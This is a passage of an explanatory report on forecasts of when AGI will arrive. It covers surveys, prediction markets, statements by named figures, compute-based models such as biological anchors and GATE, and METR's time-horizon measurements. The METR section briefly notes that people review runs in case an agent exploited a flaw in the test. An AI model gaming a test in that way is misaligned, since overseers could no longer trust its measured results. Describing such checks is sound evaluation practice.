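These years assume that AGI arrives before 2100, so the experts' overall chance of AGI by 2050 is below 50%. A rough estimate is 0.8 × 50% = 40%, and the same calculation gives 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065. If the probability rises evenly between 2050 and 2065, the overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057 or 2058.

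Even this is only an approximation, because the 80% and the 2050 are medians of separate answers and may come from different people. Suppose a panel has three members:

| Panellist | AGI before 2100 | By 2050, if before 2100 | By 2050 overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 90% | 86% |
| B | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| C | 30% | 50% | 15% |

The median answers in the first two columns are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%, but the median panellist's overall chance is only 16%. To find the unconditional median, the institute would have to multiply each person's answers before taking the median.

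Asking when the panel will agree that a system is AGI allows the question to be settled without a universally accepted test, but it makes the answer depend on the panellists' future opinions as well as on the technology. A panellist who expects AGI in 2035 may still answer 2040 if she thinks her colleagues will be slow to accept it. People may also raise their standards as machines improve, and the panel's membership will change well before 2100. Most of these effects would make the date of agreement later than the date the system arrives. An overexcited panel could also declare AGI too early, as some executives arguably have.

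The panel's expectations have been rising slowly. In the summer of 2025 and again nine months later, 264 of its experts and superforecasters predicted how much AI will matter by 2040, on a scale where level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. The average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among the experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among the superforecasters. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer. LEAP's members forecast a late date for AGI as the institute defines it, but many of them expect AI to become as important as electricity before that date.

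### A poll from October 2026

Respondents to a smaller, more recent poll predicted much earlier dates. The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers online between 1 and 9 October 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those it was trained for.

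By that definition, 22.3% of the researchers said AGI already exists. Another 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years. In total, 66% thought AGI was already here or expected it by about the end of 2031. Only 3.9% said it was impossible.

The same researchers were less sure how AGI would be reached. Of the 103, 52.4% said that it requires a fundamental breakthrough, 26.2% that current methods may be enough, and 19.4% that they are enough. At least 19 must think both that AGI requires a breakthrough and that it will exist within five years or already does. Those of them who put it in the future are relying on a discovery that nobody has made yet, which is a weaker basis for a forecast than a trend in existing systems.

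This poll is nearly two years newer than the AI Impacts survey, and its definition covers only intellectual work and does not require machines to be cheaper than people. It also has about a fifteenth as many respondents as the 2024 survey, and a small online poll can easily attract people who follow the subject closely. Because of these differences, comparing the two results doesn't show how far opinion has moved since 2024.

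### Metaculus and prediction markets

Metaculus's volunteers can revise their forecasts at any time, so the site's medians can reflect news sooner than an occasional survey. In its review of AGI forecasts, 80,000 Hours tracked the harder of the site's two questions, whose criteria include assembling a model car. In 2020 the median was about 50 years away. By December 2024 the forecasters gave a 25% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2031. The median date had moved about four decades earlier in four years, far more than the AI Impacts date moved over a similar period.

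The forecasters are volunteers, and people who find AGI plausible are more likely to spend time forecasting it. They also have to predict when somebody will satisfy a particular checklist, which matters most for the easier question, on "weakly general AI". If the Atari game is the main item left, the date for that question depends partly on whether a laboratory chooses to test a system on it under the required conditions.

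Prediction markets add a financial incentive. A trader buys a contract that pays $1 if an event happens by a given date and nothing otherwise. If the contract costs 30 cents and she thinks the chance is 50%, she expects to profit by buying, and her purchase pushes the price up. The price therefore reflects the views of people willing to bet on them. Manifold, which hosts a copy of the harder Metaculus question, uses play money, so its traders risk mainly their standing on the site.

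This mechanism works poorly over long periods. For example, at the end of 2026 a trader might consider a contract that pays $1 if AGI exists by the end of 2040, on an exchange that pays no interest. If she could earn 4% a year elsewhere, that future $1 is worth 1/1.04^14, or about 58 cents, to her when she buys. If she thinks AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by then, the contract is worth 29 cents to her, and so is the opposite contract, which pays if AGI does not arrive. She has no reason to trade while the first contract's price is between 29 and 71 cents, so a badly wrong price can persist for years.

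AGI creates further problems for traders. Someone who bets on its arrival may win when money matters much less, or when the exchange no longer exists to pay her. Traders must also guess how a judge will interpret the definition of AGI. Contracts that end within a year or two avoid most of these problems, but they give little information about the 2030s.

### Forecasts by named individuals

Individual forecasts are harder to compare because the speakers choose their own terms. Three essays from 2024 did much to spread the idea that AGI was close: former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, Sam Altman's *The Intelligence Age*, and Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*. Yann LeCun gave a much longer estimate on Lex Fridman's podcast that year, and OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy gave his own on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in 2025. Gary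 Marcus's position comes from his bet with Miles Brundage over their ten tasks.

The newest statements come from Google DeepMind. CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports* gives Shane Legg's forecast, and Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports what Hassabis told The Wall Street Journal's magazine.

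| Forecaster | Date of statement | What is forecast | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun | March 2024 | Human-level AI | At least a decade, probably much more |
| Aschenbrenner | June 2024 | AI that can do an AI researcher's work | "Strikingly plausible" by 2027 |
| Altman | September 2024 | Superintelligence | Possibly in "a few thousand days", perhaps longer |
| Amodei | October 2024 | AI smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields | As early as 2026, perhaps much later |
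| Marcus | December 2024 | Success at eight of the ten tasks | Not by the end of 2027 |
| Karpathy | October 2025 | AGI | About a decade |
| Legg | September 2026 | Minimal AGI | 50% by 2028 |
| Hassabis | 2026, after May | AGI | 2028 or 2029 |

Only Legg gives a probability. Amodei named the earliest date he found plausible, so he would not be proved wrong if no such system existed at the end of 2026. Altman's "few thousand days" would end in March 2030 if he meant 2,000 days and in December 2032 if he meant 3,000. People often quote Amodei's and Altman's statements as if they were median forecasts.

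In December 2025, Hassabis said that AGI could be five to ten years away, or roughly 2030 to 2035. By May 2026, he was suggesting about 2030 or possibly sooner. Tom's Guide attributes part of his growing confidence to progress with AI agents.

Hassabis's forecast is also hard to reconcile with Legg's. Google DeepMind's definition of AGI sets a higher standard than Legg's minimal AGI. If AGI by that definition is expected in 2028 or 2029, minimal AGI should probably arrive sooner, yet Legg gives it only an even chance by 2028. Hassabis may have meant the most likely dates rather than the date by which he sees an even chance of AGI, or he may be more optimistic than Legg.

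Optimists and sceptics agree on some of what AI still lacks. In April 2026 Hassabis listed continual learning (the ability to keep learning from new experience after training), better memory and more consistent reasoning. Karpathy had also given the lack of continual learning as a reason for his ten-year estimate. The two camps disagree mainly about how long these problems will take to solve. LeCun has a more basic objection, as he thinks language models are the wrong starting point.

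The blogger Scott Alexander sets out both sides of this disagreement in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He thinks AI already has enough raw intelligence but is easily confused and poor at acting independently, and that these weaknesses are shrinking. AI that speeds up AI research could bring the date forward. A shortage of computing power around 2028, or a failure to solve memory and continual learning, could push it back.

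Alexander also forecasts the delay before wide use, which few others do. He gives a 50% chance that AI will be doing half of knowledge-work jobs within ten years of being able to do 90% of them, and a 25% chance that this will take less than three years. His 2034 median doesn't include this delay, which may be longer than the wait until 2034.

### Inside knowledge and commercial interest

Unlike outsiders, company leaders see unreleased models, such as the three that METR found at Anthropic, and know how much their own researchers accomplish with them. Some outsiders predict similarly early dates without that access. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a November 2026 update from the AI Futures Project whose title puts an "intelligence explosion", a runaway acceleration of AI progress, in 2027.

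Seeing models several months before their release can't by itself explain the twenty-year gap between Hassabis's forecast and that of LEAP's experts. If it did, the experts would adopt his date as soon as those models came out. Most of the disagreement must be about how to define AGI and what happens after the next few models, which company leaders also have to extrapolate.

Company leaders have reasons to sound confident, since the prospect of AGI helps them raise money, recruit researchers and win customers. Hassabis has also acknowledged that he intended some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take the technology more seriously. This makes his public statements a less direct guide to his private estimate. The companies' heavy spending on computing shows that they expect demand for AI to grow, but it is weaker evidence about AGI because the investment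 could pay off with less capable systems.

People who think AGI is near are more likely to found or join a company trying to build it, so agreement among its staff partly reflects who chose to work there, even if everyone is sincere. Journalists then favour the most striking date. For example, Tom's Guide ran a headline about human-level AI arriving by 2028, although Hassabis gave 2028 or 2029.

Sceptics have interests too. LeCun now leads a company that is pursuing an alternative to language models, and Marcus has built much of his public reputation on criticising them. Superforecasters are a useful comparison because most have no stake in either side. Their median of 2047 is close to the experts' 2050, which suggests that commercial interest does not set LEAP's experts apart from other careful forecasters. Both groups may still be too slow to respond to recent progress. Company leaders'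 forecasts deserve the most weight for the next year or so, when the systems may already be in training, and much less for dates that depend on research nobody has done yet.

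## Forecasts from computing power

A forecaster can also calculate a date for AGI from the computation that developers use to train their models. She estimates how much computation training an AGI would take, projects how much developers will be able to afford each year, and finds the first year in which they can afford enough. Sarma and colleagues find that the central estimates from this kind of forecast now fall in the 2030s. Outsiders can estimate how much computation developers use from their chips and spending, and models trained with more computation have generally been better. It is much harder to estimate how much an AGI would need.

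### Effective compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that a developer's chips perform while training a model. By Epoch AI's estimates, the first model to use more than 10^26 operations was Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025. Better training methods also matter, because they achieve the same performance with fewer operations. Effective compute combines the two:

effective compute = physical operations × efficiency

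Efficiency is 1 in a chosen base year. If methods improve until a model needs only a third as many operations, efficiency is 3, and 10^26 physical operations count as 3 × 10^26 effective ones.

In a hypothetical example, the largest training run in September 2025 uses 5 × 10^26 operations. Physical compute then grows 5-fold a year and efficiency 3-fold, so effective compute grows 15-fold. The wait until it reaches a requirement R is:

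years = log(R / (5 × 10^26)) / log(15)

If AGI needs 10^30 operations, it would arrive in about 2.8 years, in mid-2028. If it needs 10^34, it would arrive in about 6.2 years, in late 2031. A ten-thousandfold difference in the requirement therefore moves the date by only about 3.4 years, as long as computing power keeps growing at the assumed rate.

### Biological anchors

This approach began with *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), a draft report written at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation. In it, Cotra used biology to estimate how much computing power it would take to train transformative AI (TAI). She uses the term to mean AI that makes economic growth about ten times faster (AXRP podcast, 2021). She imagined a model that could do almost everything a remote worker does, which is close to many definitions of AGI.

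Her main estimate has four inputs:

- **Operations per second (F).** The human brain performs the equivalent of roughly 10^15 operations per second. She assumed that a transformative model would need ten times as many, because the designs of 2020 seemed less sophisticated than the brain.
- **Size (P).** Neural networks of a given type perform a fairly constant number of operations per parameter, or weight. This implied about 3 × 10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses.
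- **Data (K × P^α).** Larger models need more training samples. Two constants, K and α, fitted to existing models, give the number of samples for a model of size P.
- **Horizon length (H).** This is roughly how long a model must work before the result shows whether it did well. It may be a second for predicting the next word and years for running a research project.

Multiplying them gives the requirement:

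training operations = F × H × K × P^α

For example, 10^16 operations per second, a horizon of 32 seconds and 2 × 10^13 samples give about 6 × 10^30 operations. Horizon length was her largest source of uncertainty. Her median requirement ranged from about 10^31 operations for short horizons to about 10^38 for long ones.

Cotra combined these estimates with three others. The lifetime anchor uses the computation a brain performs while a person grows up, about 10^24 operations over 30 years. Training Grok-3 took a hundred times as much computation and did not produce an AGI, which counts against this anchor. The evolution anchor adds up the computation of animal brains throughout evolutionary history. The genome anchor assumes a model with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes. She assigned a 10% probability to every anchor being far too low.

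To turn the computing requirement into a date, Cotra projected hardware prices, developers' willingness to spend, and efficiency. Her median forecast was about 2050. In August 2022 she moved it to 2040, as Stein-Perlman reported in *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040* (2022). She had come to think that automating most AI research would be enough, since this would soon lead to AI that could do everything else. Programming also seemed learnable through training on short tasks, and a dollar had bought nearly ten times as much computation in 2020 as she had assumed.

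Her forecast for efficiency was the furthest off. According to the Astral Codex Ten retrospective *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, she expected efficiency to rise by about 30% a year, but it roughly tripled each year. She had relied mainly on a study of an image-recognition task, in which the computation needed for a fixed score halved every 16 months. She then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers could not work directly on a task that no model could yet do. Later research found that efficiency improves much faster on difficult tasks than on easy ones like the task in that study. She had warned that she had spent the least time on this part of the model.

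Her forecasts of spending and hardware prices were fairly close, but effective compute grew about 10.7-fold a year, not the 3.6-fold that *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* attributes to her forecast. Over five years, the actual rate multiplies effective compute by about 140,000 and the forecast rate by about 600. 80,000 Hours notes that superforecasters surveyed in 2022 also made predictions about training compute that had already proved wrong.

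### Semi-informative priors

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) asked what someone should believe about when AGI will arrive if they had been isolated since AI research began in 1956 and knew only how much effort went into the field each year and that nobody had built AGI. He did not use the brain to estimate how much computing power AGI requires. He defined AGI as AI that can perform virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

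He started from Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for estimating the chance of an event from past successes and failures. After n failures and no successes, the rule gives the next attempt a 1/(n + 2) chance of success. If each year from 1956 to 2020 counts as a failed attempt, the chance of AGI by 2036 is about 20%. But the rule also implies a 50% chance that researchers would succeed in their first year, which is absurdly high.

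Davidson therefore chose a lower first-year chance, 1/X. With his preferred setting for how quickly failures should reduce confidence, the chance of success within the next m years is:

probability = m / (X + n + m − 1)

With X = 300, n = 64 and m = 16, this is 16/379, or about 4%. He chose X by comparing AGI with other ambitious technologies, and considered values from 100 to 1,000 reasonable.

He also counted attempts by growth in the computation used for the largest AI systems, instead of by calendar years. When computation grows fast, this method counts many attempts in a few years, which raises the central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 to 15%. For his overall forecast, he gave initial weights of 30% each to calendar time, researchers' time and computation, and 10% to AGI being impossible. The result was an 8% chance by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other inputs he found plausible gave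 between 1% and 18% by 2036.

If the calendar version counts 2021 to 2026 as six more failures, the chance of AGI by 2036 falls to 2.6%, even though AI improved enormously in those years. Because the method leaves out that progress, its result is not a current forecast. It is useful as a starting point to be adjusted for progress, as Davidson intended.

### Davidson's takeoff model and GATE

Davidson's 2023 model again uses a training requirement, with a median of 10^36 operations. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, he explains that AI in the model improves continuously as developers use more compute and find better algorithms. Cotra had projected fixed trends, but in Davidson's model AI speeds up the research that improves chips and algorithms. According to the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Davidson's model divides that research into tasks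 and estimates how much more effective compute it takes to go from automating 20% of them to automating all of them. These changes moved the median date for AGI from 2053 to 2043.

In 2025 John Crox updated the model with Epoch AI's data and got a date of about 2030. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* attributes the earlier date to faster growth in effective compute. But Crox also lowered the requirement from 10^36 to about 10^32, because AI could already do some AI research tasks. At 10.7-fold growth a year, the lower requirement alone brings the date forward by almost four years.

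Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) adds the rest of the economy. Investment buys compute and research, compute automates work, and the extra output pays for more investment. GATE is a simulator in which users choose the assumptions, so it has no single forecast date. Its main defaults are:

| Input | Default | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Largest training run, start of 2025 | 5 × 10^25 operations | 2 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 |
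| Requirement for automating all tasks | 10^36.5 operations | 10^33 to 10^41 |
| Initial spending on compute | $200 billion a year | $50 billion to $800 billion |

If effective compute grew 15-fold every year, it would reach the default requirement in early 2034. The date would be early 2031 for the lowest requirement in the range and 2038 for the highest. Grok-3 exceeded the default value for the largest training run within two months of the simulation's starting date. The requirement comes from Cotra's work, which assumed 2020 methods, but *GATE* measures efficiency from 2025 and apparently does not convert the figure. If efficiency tripled each year in between, converting it would mean that effective compute reached the requirement another two years earlier.

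GATE itself does not assume constant growth. Its equation for efficiency, S, is:

growth rate of S = θ × S^(−φ) × I^λ

I is spending on software research, and θ, φ and λ are constants. With the default values, ten times as much spending raises the growth rate by only about 38%, while a tenfold gain in efficiency roughly halves it. Progress therefore slows unless research spending grows very quickly. The model assumes that a planner with perfect foresight chooses investment for society as a whole. Real companies don't know what their next AI system will be able to do, although an optional setting adds some of this uncertainty to the model.

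### How long the growth can last

Fivefold annual growth in physical compute soon becomes extremely expensive. At that rate, the hypothetical training run of 5 × 10^26 operations in September 2025 would grow to 10^30 by mid-2030. *GATE* puts the price of an Nvidia H100, the leading training chip when Epoch AI wrote the paper, at about $30,000 and its output at roughly 3 × 10^22 operations a year. A run of 10^30 physical operations would therefore occupy about 33 million H100s for a year. The chips would cost $1 trillion, before buildings and networking, and draw 23 gigawatts at roughly 700 watts each. Newer chips will reduce both the cost and the power draw.

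Spending more money cannot remove every bottleneck immediately. Chip factories take about two years to build, so rapid expansion is much more expensive in GATE. Developers can get more computation from existing chips by training for longer or devoting more of them to one model, but only until a single run takes up all the chips and time available. Data may also run short because larger models need more of it, but GATE leaves out the supply and quality of data. Developers can generate new problems with checkable answers, which is easier for mathematics and programming than for work whose quality takes months to judge.

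Better methods could keep effective compute growing after physical growth slows, but estimates of their contribution vary widely. The studies that *GATE* cites find that the computation needed for a fixed result halves every 9 to 16 months, which means efficiency grows 1.7-fold to 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI estimates threefold growth a year, while Cotra estimated 30%. Over five years, efficiency would grow 243-fold at Epoch AI's rate and less than 4-fold at Cotra's. Epoch AI also considers limits on total further efficiency gains, ranging from 50-fold to 100-million-fold. Threefold annual growth would reach the lowest limit in under four years.

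Training compute has not always risen from one leading model to the next. OpenAI probably used less for GPT-5, released in August 2025, than for GPT-4.5, released earlier that year. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) suggests that GPT-5 was probably not built on a substantially better pretrained model (the product of the first stage of training). This is some evidence that OpenAI expected more from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models train on problems with checkable answers.

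Developers can also improve a model's results by letting it work longer on each problem. Under GATE's default assumptions, using a hundred times more computation this way improves results as much as using ten times more in training. AI could therefore keep improving even if training runs stopped growing for a while, and the size of the largest run is a less reliable guide to what AI can do.

Redwood Research expected growth in compute to begin slowing around 2029. To see how a slowdown would affect the forecast, suppose effective compute in the earlier hypothetical example grows 15-fold a year until the end of 2030, then only doubles each year.

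| Operations needed for AGI | Growth stays at 15-fold | Growth slows after 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^30 | 2028 | 2028 |
| 10^34 | 2031 | 2034 |
| 10^36 | 2033 | 2041 |
| 10^38 | 2035 | 2047 |

A ten-thousandfold increase in the computing power AGI requires delays its arrival by 3.4 years before the slowdown, but by about 13 years after it. A forecaster who spreads her probability for this requirement evenly across the powers of ten between 10^30 and 10^38 would give AGI about a 15% chance of arriving in each year from mid-2028 to the end of 2030, and less than 4% in each year after that. This is why forecasters who expect a slowdown around 2030 often say that AGI will come either soon or much later. Cotra's 2022 forecast had a similar shape, with a later slowdown. She gave transformative AI a 35% chance by 2036 and 50% by 2040, but only 60% by 2050, partly because she doubted that developers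 could keep increasing their spending so quickly.

### Whether enough computation would produce AGI

No known amount of computation guarantees AGI. We can't tell from an estimate of the brain's operations per second which operations matter or how to train a machine to perform them. If current methods lack something essential, larger training runs might produce better language models indefinitely without producing an AGI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, distrusted the anchors and expected new methods to make the calculation obsolete. The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's result depended mainly on assuming that computing would keep getting cheaper, since at a low enough price even simulating evolution would be affordable.

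Defenders reply that the method does not need an exact estimate of the computing power required. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* points out that Cotra's result barely changes if she keeps only the most plausible anchor, a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days. It also argues that AI has improved fairly predictably with effective compute since 2020, without the kind of new method that Yudkowsky expected. Correcting the growth rates in these forecasting models gives dates close to those many forecasters now expect.

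The steady progress since 2020 is good evidence that more effective compute will continue to improve AI for some time. The agreement with current forecasts is weaker evidence, because many of those forecasters rely on the same data and similar models. The estimated compute requirement spans many powers of ten, but the true requirement could still fall outside that range, and Cotra's 10% allowance for a much larger one was a judgment.

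These models can also be overconfident because of how they handle uncertainty. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, criticised Cotra's model for using single values for hardware prices and efficiency instead of ranges. As a result, it gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those typically forecast today. Sarma and colleagues want researchers independent of the AI companies to test such models as rigorously as climate models are tested, including by checking their predictions against what happens.

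## Forecasts from the length of tasks AI can complete

Forecasters can extrapolate the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would take, which reflects AI's abilities more directly than computing power does. METR's measure, the time horizon, rose from about four minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026. If the horizon keeps doubling at the same rate, AI could complete month-long software projects before 2030. But on the tasks that OpenAI and Google researchers give their own agents, AI is reliable only for work that takes a person minutes.

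### How METR measures a time horizon

In the first half of 2026, METR used a suite of 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks take a person from a few seconds to 16 hours or more. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure.

METR first pays professionals, who have about five years' relevant experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can, and times them. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so if one person takes two hours and another takes eight, METR counts it as a four-hour task. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. Software scores the results, and people review suspicious runs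 in case the agent exploited a flaw in the test.

METR then fits a logistic curve to show how the agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the 50% horizon, meaning the task length at which the chance of success is 50%, and b sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the curve gives an 80% chance. With h = 16 hours and b = 0.85, the 80% horizon is 3.1 hours. These horizons match METR's May 2026 estimates for Claude Mythos Preview, if its 50% horizon was exactly 16 hours.

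A two-hour horizon describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long the agent works. When agents succeed, they typically finish several times faster than people. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that the agent has an even chance at every two-hour task. METR once put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

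### From minutes to hours

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists most of the horizons below. The figure for Claude Opus 4.5 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), and the figure for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview comes from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
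| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | METR's estimate dates from May 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The last two figures are very uncertain. METR's 95% confidence interval is 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and 8.5 to 55 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, so the estimates alone cannot show which model is better. To find where success falls to 50%, METR needs many tasks that are too hard for the model and many that are easy enough. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, so a few results on those can change the estimate a lot. Cotra, who now works at METR, adds that the human times for long tasks are more often guesses. METR therefore warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

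METR has twice added longer tasks to its test suite. With Time Horizon 1.1, METR (2026) raised the number of tasks that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31 and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the second revision on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some of the new tasks are far longer than any in the original suite, and others are more open-ended. Some abilities are still growing exponentially.

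Models did less well at tasks that require judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish.

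### How quickly the horizon doubles

Forecasters use three main doubling times:

- **About seven months.** METR's original study found this rate for models from 2019 to early 2025. It means the horizon grows about 3.3-fold a year.
- **About four months.** Newsroom America gives this rate in its account of METR's chart. It means eightfold growth a year.
- **89 days.** METR found this rate in January 2026 for models released since 2024. It means 17-fold growth a year.

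The Epoch Capabilities Index supports the middle rate. Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* describes a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five-point rise in the index. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double about every 4.3 months.

The fastest rate may not last. The post *METR Time Horizons* interprets the January data as roughly tenfold growth a year, up from threefold before 2024, and expects a slower pace to return in 2026 or 2027. It argues that reinforcement learning will by then take up a sizable share of developers' spending on compute. Developers can multiply that spending quickly while it is small, but once it is large, it can grow only about as fast as their whole budget.

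Errors in estimates of how long tasks take humans affect the time horizons more than their doubling time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis, allowing for failed human attempts, small numbers of testers and guessed times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between testers would make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. If every horizon is wrong by the same factor, the trend line shifts up or down but the doubling time stays the same.

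An error in the recorded human completion times that grows with task length would change the estimated growth rate of AI's time horizon. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR used more skilled people for harder tasks. If METR did, its recorded times for those tasks are too short, and AI's time horizon has grown faster than METR estimated.

The growth rate also depends on whether each doubling is equally hard. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Between GPT-4 and o1, the best models passed through most of this easier range. Some of the rapid growth in 2024, when the 89-day trend begins, may therefore reflect the use of human time as the scale. Outside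 that range, difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, so growth since o1 is a better guide.

### Extrapolating to a month of work

A working month is about 167 hours, or a twelfth of a 2,000-hour working year. An 80% horizon of 3.1 hours has to grow 54-fold to reach that, which takes about 5.75 doublings. The table gives the resulting dates, along with dates for a 50% horizon that starts at 16 hours.

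| Horizon in May 2026 | Doubling every 89 days | Every four months | Every seven months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon, 3.1 hours | October 2027 | April 2028 | September 2029 |
| 50% horizon, 16 hours | March 2027 | June 2027 | April 2028 |

METR estimated the 89-day rate from the 50% horizon, so the October 2027 date assumes that the 80% horizon grows equally fast. METR reports very similar trends for the two, so the assumption is reasonable for its own tasks. The starting point matters less than the rate. Starting from Naam's figure of four hours for Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon would bring the dates forward by only one to three months.

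All these dates also assume that growth remains exponential. METR found that an exponential curve fitted the horizons of models up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a finite date. It has seen no evidence of a slowdown. But a shortage of computing power could slow future growth, and AI that speeds up AI research, which METR studied at Anthropic, could accelerate it.

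### Real tasks at OpenAI and Google

Naam argues that benchmarks overstate AI's ability to do real research, and puts the 80% horizon on such work at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolating METR's results with the Epoch Capabilities Index gives roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six for Google, which is 33 and 41 times as long.

His figures come from data the companies published. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) charted how often agents succeeded at researchers' tasks of different lengths between January and July. Google DeepMind published a similar chart for a single period when it announced Gemini 4 Argon. OpenAI then extended its data to October in a November update with the same main title. Naam's 16 minutes is longer than the horizon OpenAI's data give directly, because he adjusted for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents'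 tools. He uses little from Anthropic, which has not released comparable data.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* update also shows large gains on longer tasks that agents completed on their own:

| Estimated human time | Success in March | Success in October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

A rough calculation from these four rates helps explain why people read the data differently. If the typical tasks in the two groups take 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the midpoints on a logarithmic scale, a logistic curve fitted to each month's rates gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. The horizon therefore doubles about every five months, not far from the four-month trend on benchmarks.

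The same curves give an 80% horizon of about 13 minutes in March and 16 minutes in October. Changing a single success rate by one percentage point can move these estimates by several minutes, so they don't establish a growth rate. But they are consistent with Naam's claim that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend predicts.

Failures unrelated to a task's length could produce this pattern. If one request in ten is impossible as written, an agent must succeed at 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. A better model may complete much longer tasks while still failing at the impossible ones. This makes Naam's adjustment reasonable, but it also makes the 80% figure depend heavily on the adjustment's size.

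Part of the gap exists because the companies and METR define a task's length differently. METR uses the time a capable newcomer would need, which is longer than the time needed by someone who already knows the project. Naam acknowledges that METR expected a difference of up to tenfold, and that *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid AI progress, also predicted a gap. If the full tenfold difference applies, the unexplained gap is only three- to fourfold, or about two doublings. At four months per doubling, that would delay a forecast by about eight months.

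Naam's comparison also uses extrapolated rather than measured horizons for recent models. METR measured 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which is about 12 times OpenAI's 16 minutes and 21 times Google's 9 minutes. This comparison probably understates the gap, because the companies' researchers had stronger models by the autumn.

OpenAI's data have weaknesses of their own. An AI classifier judges whether the agent succeeded, the human times are estimates, and OpenAI leaves out tasks with uncertain outcomes. Researchers also choose which tasks to delegate. OpenAI reports that they increasingly delegate longer and higher-level work, so the success rates may understate how much the agents have improved. But researchers may not delegate tasks they expect an agent to fail, which would make the agents look better than they are. In the September data, people also intervened at least once in more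 than half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks.

OpenAI says its models perform worse on employees' real tasks than on the easier, more checkable tasks in METR's original suite, according to Newsroom America. People disagree about how much this gap matters for forecasts. Hanania, in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, cites Naam's chart in defending the view that AI is a normal technology. Someone who expects exponential growth to continue can reply that about seven doublings would close even a hundredfold gap.

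From 16 minutes, a working month is 9.3 doublings away. Starting in October 2026, AI would reach it in January 2029 if task length doubles every 89 days, in November 2029 if it doubles every four months, and in March 2032 if it doubles every seven months. If Naam is right that reliability on real tasks grows more slowly than these rates, the dates would be later. His starting point is good evidence that the benchmark dates are too early for real research work. His claim about growth is less certain because it covers only a few months at one company.

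### What the horizon leaves out

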